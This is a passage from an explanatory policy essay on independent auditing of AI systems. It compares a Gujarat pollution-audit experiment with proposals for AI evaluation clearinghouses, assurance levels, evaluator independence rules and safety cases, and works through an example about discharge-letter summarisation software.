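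The rechecks would be easy to copy for AI scores. A second assessor could test the same version on new letters. One result would be weak evidence, but across 20 systems with true rates around 90 per cent, an average difference of more than about 1.3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the first assessor's scores were higher by that much, it would suggest that they had been inflated. The sample would have to include systems that failed, because those that passed did so partly by luck and would score lower on average the second time even if the first assessor had been honest.

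### Copying Gujarat

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for American AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee private auditing firms and assign them to audits, which an industry fee would help pay for. The proposal states that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen. That overstates the problem, because independent outsiders also assess AI, though they lack inside access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments use public information and products open to anyone.

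Because the fee is voluntary, developers who expect a bad report can stay out, even though they most need an audit. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

A common pool may be easier to fund than it sounds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has itself called for licensing and pooled funding. A clearinghouse would also have plenty of firms to assign, since the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British market alone, but it would first have to find out which of them are competent.

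Brundage and colleagues focus more on how deeply an auditor can look. They define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for the most advanced AI in general. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

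| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues (tested) | Random assignment | Central pool, flat fee | Independent agency, unannounced visits |
| Federation of American Scientists (proposed) | Clearinghouse | Voluntary industry fee | Clearinghouse with government oversight |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposed) | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Urges a search for alternatives to payment by the company | Non-profit "auditor of auditors" under government-approved standards |

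The levels would help a buyer who understood them, but they could also create false assurance. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how good the system is. A dangerous system could receive a thorough level 2 audit, and its developer could advertise the level without the findings. Several people behind the proposal also work for organisations that assess AI, so they may benefit if it succeeds.

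The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more cautious. CDT (2025) ranks assessments by independence, but notes that self-assessments can be more thorough because a company's own staff have direct access. It also sees the appeal of defined standards, which can trigger repairs or decide whether a product reaches the market. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A clearinghouse wouldn't have helped there, because even a completely independent auditor can be required to check the wrong thing.

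Written rules about independence also leave gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), a severe critic of the group, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the rules can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. If a clearinghouse assigned evaluators, that would deal with this last problem, as long as developers couldn't refuse the evaluator it sent.

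Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should require developers of the most powerful AI systems to have evaluators inside their companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An evaluator based there would hear about changes sooner than one who visits once a year, but she might grow closer to the people she is meant to judge.

### Judging an argument instead of a score

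A regulator could also ask the developer for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An assessor would then look for flaws in it.

The vendor of the discharge-letter software might argue as follows. Tests show that at most 14 per cent of summaries contain an error. Doctors check each summary against the letter and catch 90 per cent of the errors. So no more than 1.4 per cent of summaries reach the family doctor with an error, and most of those errors are harmless.

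The assessor would ask how the vendor knows that doctors catch 90 per cent of errors. If doctors have begun to trust the certificate and now catch only half, up to 7 per cent of summaries go out with an error. A test of the software alone would not reveal this. She would also ask which errors are harmless, and whether the missed blood tests are among the errors that doctors overlook.

This is harder to over-fit because the vendor doesn't know what the assessor will ask and so can't train on a fixed list of questions. A good answer also usually requires new evidence. Gasser and colleagues prefer this kind of oversight for the same reason. They would ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, rather than whether a system has reached a predetermined number.

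But vendors can learn to write persuasive arguments without building safer systems, particularly if they know what their assessor likes to read. The method also needs testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an approach to evaluating AI should cover outcomes as well as process, give assessors clear instructions, and be backed by empirical evidence that it is usable and effective. Without that evidence, a regulator who replaced the score with an assessor's opinion would still be relying on something of doubtful validity.

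The dependence on judgement also makes a lenient assessor harder to catch. In Gujarat, a second reading could show that the first was false. But if a second assessor rejects a safety case that the first accepted, they may disagree in good faith. A regulator would need many cases to distinguish leniency from honest disagreement. If one assessor accepted 45 of 50 safety cases and independent assessors accepted only 30 of the same 50, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

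A regulator can require both a minimum score and a safety case. No argument could override the minimum, which would prevent the kind of adjustments that credit-rating agencies made for their clients, and the safety case would cover whatever the score leaves out. The discharge-letter software, for example, would need to get at least 180 of 200 summaries right, and its vendor would have to explain who catches the errors in the rest.
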